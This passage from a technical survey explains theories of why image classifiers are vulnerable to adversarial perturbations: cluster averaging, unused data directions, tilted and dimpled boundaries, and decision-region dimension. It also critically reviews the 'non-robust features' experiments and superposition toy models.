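Subtracting 1% of every +1 centre from the input and adding 1% of every −1 centre ties the two classes. Each centre's share is tiny, but together the 50 subtractions lower the first unit to 0.5 and the 50 additions raise the second to 0.5. The total change has length 10, while the nearest centre with the other label is 141 away. A random change of length 10 typically moves the score by less than 0.01.

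Frei and colleagues' robust network has a separate unit for each cluster, with a threshold that keeps it inactive on all other clusters. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding small amounts of many cluster centres to an input, and has to move the input a distance of about 50 to change its classification.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small random weights leads to the averaging network. After a finite number of steps, the weights of each unit are close to an equal mixture of all the centres with one label. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, up to a constant factor. But averaging also appeared in a simulation with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions.

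If the labels identify each example's cluster instead of only its class, the same training method produces a network that has a separate unit for each centre and is about as robust as possible. Finer labels don't guarantee this by themselves, because averaging networks can also fit them, but the training method's implicit bias happens to favour the robust network here.

To test this on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels, then attacked both on the two-group task. The network trained on ten labels was more robust, and a similar test on MNIST gave the same result. However, ordinary networks already train on ten labels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, and attackers still fool them easily. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks also merge many local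 features within a class. If so, robustness might require much finer labels, but nobody knows what the separate features in a photograph are.

The bias also depends on the network's design. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar clustered data and replaced the rectified linear unit with a polynomial version of it. The units then tended to learn individual cluster centres, and the resulting classifier was robust, so gradient descent does not always lead to fragile solutions, even on such data. All these results are for two-layer networks without convolution, and photographs do not form a few tight clusters at right angles. The results prove that training can miss a robust solution, but not that it does so on photographs.

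### Directions in which the data do not vary

The cluster results concern directions that separate the classes, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the pixels. The data hardly vary in many other directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%.

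Suppose one pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is a sum of terms, each proportional to the value of the corresponding pixel. For the black pixel, every term is zero, so its weights keep their random starting values throughout training. These weights have no effect on test images, where the pixel is also black, but they affect the output if an attacker brightens the pixel.

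The same argument works for any direction in which the data do not vary. Let $\ell$ be the number of such directions out of $d$, and suppose $k$ of the network's $m$ hidden units are active on an input. For standard starting weights, Melamed and colleagues proved that the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions almost always has a length of at least

$$
\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .
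$$

If half the units are active and 2,974 of 3,072 directions are unused, this is 0.49. By a second theorem, moving in a single unused direction can flip the label of every input, though the distance depends on the input. The theorem requires $\ell$ to be much larger than the number of hidden units. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, this allows at most eight hidden units, so the theorem covers no realistic network.

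The argument implies two remedies. Starting with smaller weights leaves less for an attacker to use, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, shrinks the unused weights at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. Attackers then needed larger changes, whether they could use only the unused directions or any direction. The starting weights made almost no difference to attacks confined to the 32 directions.

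Photographs are a less extreme case. In CIFAR-10, the remaining 2,974 directions still contain 10% of the variance, so training does adjust the weights along them.

### Tilted and dimpled boundaries

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) analysed directions in which the data vary only slightly. They began with an objection to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. They trained a linear classifier on images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An image reaches the classifier's boundary only when its right half is turned grey, and at that point a person can't tell the class either. It is therefore possible for a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs to have no adversarial examples.

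Their own explanation is that a boundary can tilt towards the data. If the images are points spread over a nearly flat sheet, with cats on the left and dogs on the right, a vertical wall between them is a good boundary, and most cats are far from it. If the wall tilts until it is almost parallel to the sheet but still crosses it along the same line, it separates the cats from the dogs just as well, but every cat now has the boundary close above or below it.

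Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly if the sheet is thin. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the variance through the sheet is a millionth of the variance along it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but their formulas imply that the typical distance to the boundary falls by a factor of about six. Tilting it from 9° to 89° changes 1.8% of the labels and reduces the distance by a factor of 57.

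Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. Their linear classifiers tilted along directions of low variance when regularisation was weak. With very strong regularisation, the classifiers approached the rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average image. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also reduces the tilt, which would explain why adversarial examples for robust networks stay closer to the set of natural images.

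*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a different shape for the decision boundary. In this account, natural images lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional sheet called the image manifold. Training first pulls the whole boundary close to this sheet, usually quickly. It then slowly pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are easier to make than a boundary that winds between thousands of images, provided the network's output changes steeply in the direction away from the sheet. This steep change lets an attacker move an image across the boundary with a tiny step.

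The model explains why adversarial perturbations look like noise. When an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as guacamole, the change doesn't look like guacamole, because it points away from the sheet rather than along it towards pictures of guacamole. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. This could explain the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images.

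Both models place the boundary close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary. A tilted flat boundary shrinks all distances by about the same factor, so an unmistakable cat is still farther from the boundary than a doubtful one, whereas a dimpled boundary should be about equally close to nearly every image, however typical the image is of its class. Comparing attack distances for typical and doubtful images could help decide between the two models.

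Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two-layer networks trained on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. The idea is harder to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly which images belong to the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) makes this point and adds that defences based on the idea have a poor record. Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with an image generator and found that most adversarial examples lay outside it. They also found some on the manifold, which unused directions cannot explain.

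### The size of a decision region

Tilting and dimples describe the boundary near the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as

$$
\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\} ,
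$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image and $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's confidence in class $c$. Their hypothesis is that this region has so many dimensions that it fills most of image space. Every image would then be close to the "cat" region, including images of dogs and trucks.

To draw a sample from the region, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the confidence in class $c$, and stop as soon as the confidence exceeds 0.9. This amounts to feature visualisation without the usual constraints. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the region's number of dimensions in two ways.

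The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$
d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .
$$

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, because most of the variation is then in one direction.

The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. The ratio is above 2 for half of all points in one dimension, but for only about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions. This method underestimates $d$ unless the number of samples grows exponentially with $d$, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower limits.

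For a standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural images of a class, the two values were about 10 and 20. The table gives participation ratios for several networks.

| Network | Values per image | Network's region | Natural images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
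| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so its region for a given text contains the images that score above a high threshold. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

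A calculation with ellipsoids shows how dimension could affect distance. If the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, the average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$
\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\!\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2 ,
$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it disappears when $d = D$. Salvatore and colleagues simulated this for CIFAR-10 with radii between 6 and 30. The squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula itself gives about 11 in the second case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

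The result is still far from an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a squared length of only about 3, which would usually be too small to reach even a full-dimensional ellipsoid of this size.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, by both estimates. The squared distance from random noise to the region was near zero for the networks whose regions had the highest dimensions and about 600 for those whose regions had the lowest. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced images of a horse, a dog and a deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

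### Whether high dimension causes the vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the high dimension of these regions causes adversarial examples, and that networks cannot become robust without lowering it. The correlation is clear, but the way they measured dimension makes the causal claim hard to assess.

Every sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A million images of plain noise, with no network involved, would give a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's ratio is almost the same, at 3,060, as expected if the sampler stops after changing the noise only slightly. The short distances confirm that it does. For standard networks, the high dimension and the short distance therefore largely reflect the same fact, that a tiny change to random noise is enough to produce a confident label, so one can't be used to explain the other.

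In the strict sense, all these regions have the same dimension, 3,072, for robust and standard networks alike. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is above 0.9 for an image, it stays above 0.9 after any sufficiently small change in any direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions, but it does not measure how far the region extends. A tiny ball around one photograph would have the maximum ratio of 3,072 and still be far from almost every other image.

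The comparison with people has a similar problem. The natural images are photographs, while the network's samples are whatever a search from noise reaches, and nobody can run the same search on a person. People would also confidently recognise a cat in drawings, in pictures with strange colours and in photographs with a lot of noise, none of which are in the natural set.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also harder to reach in robust networks. Standard networks often classify photographs with more than 95% confidence, but robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in the photographs they classify correctly. Most photographs of cats are therefore outside a robust network's "cat" region. The sampler has to move much further to exceed 0.9 in a robust network, which by itself would increase the distance and could lower the participation ratio. Setting the threshold relative to each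 network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

Salvatore and colleagues checked whether the distances they measured from noise are informative about photographs by also starting the search for the "truck" region from natural images of other classes. These distances were only slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were closely correlated across the networks. The region is therefore close to natural images as well as to noise. They did not report the dimension of the samples found this way, which would have tested the main claim more directly.

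For robust networks, these distances are also far too large to explain successful attacks. The squared distances to their regions are in the hundreds, yet attacks with a squared change of at most 3 fool the best of these networks on more than a quarter of the test images. An attack only has to make some wrong class score higher than the right one, which can happen at a confidence far below 0.9.

One network in the comparison had 43% robust accuracy, although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore be much more robust than a standard one while at least some of its regions remain nearly as high-dimensional by this measure. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension. The claim that lower dimension causes robustness would have much better support if training a network to lower it, without adversarial training,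 raised robust accuracy.

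## Experiments that train networks on adversarial images

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a bird so that a network classifies it as a cat. The added pattern may exploit a flaw in that one network, or it may be a faint pattern that photographs of real cats also contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training new networks on altered images and checking what the networks had learned.

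People cite this work for three claims. The evidence is strong that photographs contain useful but non-robust features, and fairly good that these features explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The third claim, that these features account for all adversarial examples, is false.

### Defining a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than most of the studies described so far. For them, it is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network computes it, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, two averages describe a feature:

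$$
\rho = \mathbb{E}\big[\, y\, f(x) \,\big], \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x + \delta) \Big]
$$

Here $\rho$ is the feature's correlation with the label on natural images, and $\gamma$ is the correlation that remains under attack. A feature is useful if $\rho$ is positive and robust if $\gamma$ is positive too. It is useful but non-robust if $\rho$ is clearly above zero and $\gamma$ is below zero. For example, in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the 10,000 weak values has a $\rho$ of 0.95 and a $\gamma$ of −0.95, while the reliable first value has a $\rho$ of 0.90 and a $\gamma$ of 0.84.

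Unlike adversarial training, which rewards a feature for $\gamma$, standard training rewards it only for $\rho$, so nothing in standard training favors the first value over the weak ones.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can satisfy it. Suppose a feature $r$ has a usefulness of 0.9 and an attacker cannot change it, while an unrelated feature $n$ is useless and an attacker can shift it by 2. The mixture $0.6r + 0.8n$ has a usefulness of 0.54, which an attack lowers to 0.54 − 1.6 = −1.06. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from $r$, which is robust.

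Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same values on all natural images but different values on images very close to them. This function is non-robust by the definition, so every dataset has non-robust features. The experiments therefore have to show more than that such features exist.

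### A training set rebuilt from robust features

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training photograph, they picked a second one at random and changed the second one's pixels over 1,000 steps, until the 2,048 numbers in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those for the first. They gave the resulting image the first photograph's label.

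What remains of the randomly chosen photograph is unrelated to that label, so only features that the robust network uses should predict the label in the new training set. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way from a standard network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
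| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training can produce a partly robust network if the training images are changed, so the training method and the architecture cannot be the whole cause of the vulnerability. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to rebuild the images, so the images probably do not simply encode the first network's weights.

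But 21.85% is far below 70.90%, and later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rebuilt images in four ways and attacked them with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The lowest robust accuracy of the four was 0.23% for images rebuilt from one robust network and 1.16% for those rebuilt from another. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

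Crawford and colleagues looked for the reason by rebuilding the dataset again, using the network trained on the "robust" images. The new images looked much like those rebuilt from a standard network. Apparently the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to have none. The images were compared only by eye, but the result fits the low accuracy at 8/255. Matching a robust network's features puts them into the images, but doesn't ensure that the next network computes them robustly.

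### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph. They used projected gradient descent to alter the photograph, by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it that class. Then they labelled the altered photograph with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with incorrect labels.

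In one version, the researchers chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they used the next class on the list, so images of birds were labeled "cat" and images of cats were labeled "deer". They trained new networks from scratch on each version and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
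| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A network can fit those labels by learning to call anything that looks like a bird a cat, but then it will get nearly every test photograph wrong. Or it can learn the faint pattern that the attack added to every image labelled "cat", which helps on unaltered photographs only if photographs of real cats contain that pattern too. If the perturbations were merely flaws of the first network, a new network could still learn to detect them, but this would not improve its accuracy on the test photographs.

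The network classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class on the list. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class of new photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the new network had mostly learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels.

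Crawford and colleagues reproduced the basic result, with accuracies of 62.0% for random classes and 33.4% for the next class. How much a network relies on the faint patterns rather than the visible ones varies more between experiments. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class version with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a smaller network, the network classified 23.7% of the test photographs correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class.

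### Leaked robust features

A network could also learn from these images through robust features, which a small perturbation can shift slightly but cannot reverse. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so without the attack the feature would average 0 for both labels. The attack moves the average to +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could learn this difference and use it on clean photographs, where the feature is ten times as strong.

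In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier that could use only these features, trained on the random-class images, got 23.5% of the clean test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. The full network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, so the linear classifier had about a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure.) Deep networks could pick up more leakage than a linear classifier can, so the true share may be larger.

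With the next class as the label, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This is expected because, in the example, a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of −0.9, which points to the wrong answer on clean photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they built the next-class version to rule out leakage. That version also rules out Goh's mixed features, because an attack would change only the useless part of such a mixture, and the robust part would teach the new network the wrong class.

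### Copying the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objects that a network can learn to classify images correctly from mislabelled ones even without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on the labelled clothing recognised 91% of real digits.

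Wallace argues that the new network can partly copy the old one because the labels come from the old network and so contain information about it. Engstrom and colleagues agree that something is copied, but say this restates their own hypothesis. For example, if the first network has learned that frogs have green backgrounds, it will label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on this label learns a feature that does help it recognize frogs.

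Both are right, but the two experiments show different things. Wallace's shows only that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of non-robust features, because the features copied in that data may well be robust ones, such as a green background. In the next-class data, the visible content consistently supports the wrong answer, so the useful information must come from the perturbation.

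A linear classifier shows how tiny perturbations can teach a network so much. Let its weights $w$ be the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and let $\hat{w}$ be $w$ scaled to length 1. An attack towards the label $t$ adds $\varepsilon t \hat{w}$ to an image. Now train a second classifier by the same rule on $m$ attacked images with the labels $t_i$:

$$
w' = \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i \,(x_i + \varepsilon\, t_i\, \hat{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i\, x_i + m\, \varepsilon\, \hat{w}
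$$

If the labels are random, the visible contents mostly cancel in the first sum, while the perturbations all add up in the second term. For 50,000 images with a length of 14, about the length of a CIFAR-10 image after subtracting the average image, the first sum has a length of around 14 × √50,000, or 3,100. With ε = 0.5, the second term has a length of 25,000, so the second classifier is almost a copy of the first.

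If every label is the opposite of the true one, the first sum is exactly $-w$. The second classifier still points the right way as long as ε is greater than the training images' average distance from the first classifier's boundary, which means the attack is strong enough to move a typical image across it.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved results of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* assumes that the training images are at right angles to one another, and shows that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn them. Their later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops this assumption and proves that a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on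 clean, correctly labelled images. The proof still assumes two classes, fixed weights in the last layer, and training in infinitely small steps, so it doesn't cover deep convolutional networks.

The later theorem holds for any data, including data with nothing general to learn. In a small example from Wallace, a network memorised random labels for 32 random points in a square, and a second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. The second network learns what the first one learned, whether or not that generalises. For CIFAR-10, the evidence that it does generalise is the second network's accuracy on photographs that neither network saw in training.

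### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues accept that these patterns predict labels, but doubt that they are useful beyond that. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of one photograph similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier to predict labels from the network's representations.

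Li and colleagues used four methods to train networks on rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with the original photographs. The lowest ratio was 0.791 with images rebuilt from a robust network and 0.307 with images rebuilt from a standard network, even though ordinary training with labels worked well on the latter. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of training and "not real features".

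This conclusion depends on their stricter definition, in which a feature is truly useful only if every method can learn from it. The result is also not very surprising, because an image rebuilt from a standard network still looks like the randomly chosen photograph it started from, with only a faint trace of the labelled class. A method trained without labels will mostly represent the visible photograph, which is unrelated to the label, rather than that trace. The experiment shows that networks need labels to find these patterns, but Ilyas and colleagues' result requires only that the patterns predict the labels of new photographs, which the experiment does not disprove.

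### Whether shared features explain transfer

If photographs contain non-robust features, separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones. An attack that fools one network by changing those features in an image should then fool the others too. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally instead, were fooled most often by adversarial examples for the ResNet-50. This correlation covers only five architectures, but it is what the explanation predicted.

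Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. This is also expected, since networks that learn different features from the same photographs should have different weaknesses.

The idea that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features fits only part of the asymmetry in transfer between standard and robust networks. An attack on a robust network has to change robust features, but a standard network can still classify the image correctly if its non-robust features support the right class. This would explain why examples made for robust networks transfer poorly to standard ones. However, examples made for standard networks transferred well to robust ones, which should be largely insensitive to non-robust features.

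In theory, adversarial examples can also transfer between networks without useful features. The universal change in Vardi and colleagues' theorem works even if the training labels are random and leave nothing to generalise. But the theorem covers only networks trained on the same inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had found transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data, which shared features explain more naturally.

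### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. The method needs ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of the same design, trained from different random weights. For a photograph with the correct label $y$ and a wrong target class $t$, the attack lowers

$$
L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y) ,
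$$

so it looks for a change that makes the network $f$ answer $t$ while the other ten keep the correct label. Nakkiran then tried the examples on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack. The table compares them with ordinary projected gradient descent at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last two columns are for a network trained on the altered images with the next-class labels.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct on clean images after training | Next class on clean images after training |
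| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations contained nothing useful for the new network to learn, so it learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Adversarial examples of this kind exist for nearly every image, within the same limit on perturbation size as ordinary adversarial examples. Non-robust features therefore cannot account for all adversarial examples.

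Nakkiran also built a dataset in which useful non-robust features play no role. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple brightness threshold withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images. By the time it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image.

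Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant that removing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They say they did not mean that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. They add that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link with transfer, since networks also learned nothing useful from examples made not to transfer. The original paper cites Nakkiran's construction in a footnote, but its main statement, that vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise, is easily read as the broader claim.

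Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are among the examples an ordinary attack finds. For each attacked ResNet-50, they trained four more copies from different random weights and averaged the copies' outputs. They scored each example by how much this average differed between the original and altered images, divided by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the average barely changes, so the attack has exploited a bug specific to the attacked network. A score near 1 means the copies also assign the altered image to a different class. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1.

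| Network | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common when the budget is barely large enough to fool the network. With a larger budget, the attack nearly always changes features that the copies share, even though bugs still exist. Nakkiran searched specifically for bugs and found them for almost every image at 8/255.

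The score measures transfer to similar networks, so using it to argue that features explain transfer would be circular. But Crawford and colleagues give independent reasons to think that it separates two kinds of example. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of the examples built by Nakkiran's method went back to their original label, compared with under 5% of ordinary ones. New networks trained on the non-transferring examples again learned almost nothing.

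The cause of the bugs is less clear. They may come from memorised label errors. They may also come from the untrained weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, since the random values of those weights differ from network to network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that superposition explains adversarial examples.

Removing bugs makes a network only slightly more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network by lowering the worst loss under small changes to the weights, rather than to the image. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but robust accuracy at 3/255 rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The average L2 change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

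## Toy models and measurements of features that share units

Some adversarial examples fool one network and almost no others, so part of the vulnerability must depend on how each network stores what it has learned. A possible cause is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Features that share units overlap, so activating one slightly activates others, and an attacker may be able to add up many of these slight activations. Researchers have tested this explanation in very small networks whose features they know exactly, and it works well there, but the evidence from image classifiers is indirect and some of it conflicts.

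### Five features in a plane

In a simple example, a layer with two units represents five features. The layer's activations are a point in a plane, and each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to a different corner, so neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. When feature 1 is fully active, the point is at the tip of its arrow. The reading for each feature is how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. This is 1 for feature 1, but there is also interference, meaning unwanted readings of cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two.

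A rectified linear unit turns the negative readings into 0, and a negative bias, a constant added before that step, removes the positive ones. With arrows of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the reading is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. Five features therefore fit into two dimensions as long as only one is present at a time.

When features 2 and 5, the two neighbours of feature 1, are active instead, their arrows partly cancel and the sum points along arrow 1. The output for feature 1 is 0.45 and the outputs for all the others are 0, so the network detects a feature that is absent and misses both that are present. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, this pair occurs together in only one input in 400. The mistake therefore adds little to the network's average error, but an attacker can produce such combinations on purpose.

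### How small overlaps add up

In a layer with hundreds of units, the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are more of them. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 400 others, and an attacker activates each of the 400 by 0.02. The target's reading rises by

$$
400 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.8 .
$$

If the 400 contributions had random signs, they would typically add up to only 0.04. A bias of −0.3 would completely suppress this interference, but an attack would still produce a false activation of 0.5.

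The attacker's change has a length of 0.02 × √400 = 0.4. Without any overlap, a change of that length could raise the target by 0.4 at most. If $o_j$ is the target's overlap with feature $j$, the best change of length $r$ raises it by

$$
r \sqrt{1 + \textstyle\sum_j o_j^2} ,
$$

which is 0.4 × √5 = 0.89 in the example. When $n$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the sum under the root is simply $n/m$, the number of features per dimension. The pentagon gives 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, or five features in two dimensions. More crowded features should therefore be easier to attack.

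Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument also relies on adding up many small contributions with well-chosen signs. Here, though, the extra effect comes from overlaps between feature directions and would disappear if all the directions were at right angles. A fifth of the best change's squared length lies along the target feature, and this component may be part of what new networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images.

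### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, let a small network choose its own arrangement. The network compresses a list $x$ of $n$ features into $m$ units and tries to recover it:

$$
h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max\big(0,\; W^{\top} h + b\big)
$$

Each column of $W$ is the vector for one feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

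With five features and two units, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when every feature was always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Opposite arrows interfere little because each feature gives the other a negative reading, which the rectified linear unit sets to zero. They fail only when both features are present and cancel. Without the rectified linear unit, the network never used superposition, because interference always increased the loss by more than storing an extra feature reduced it.

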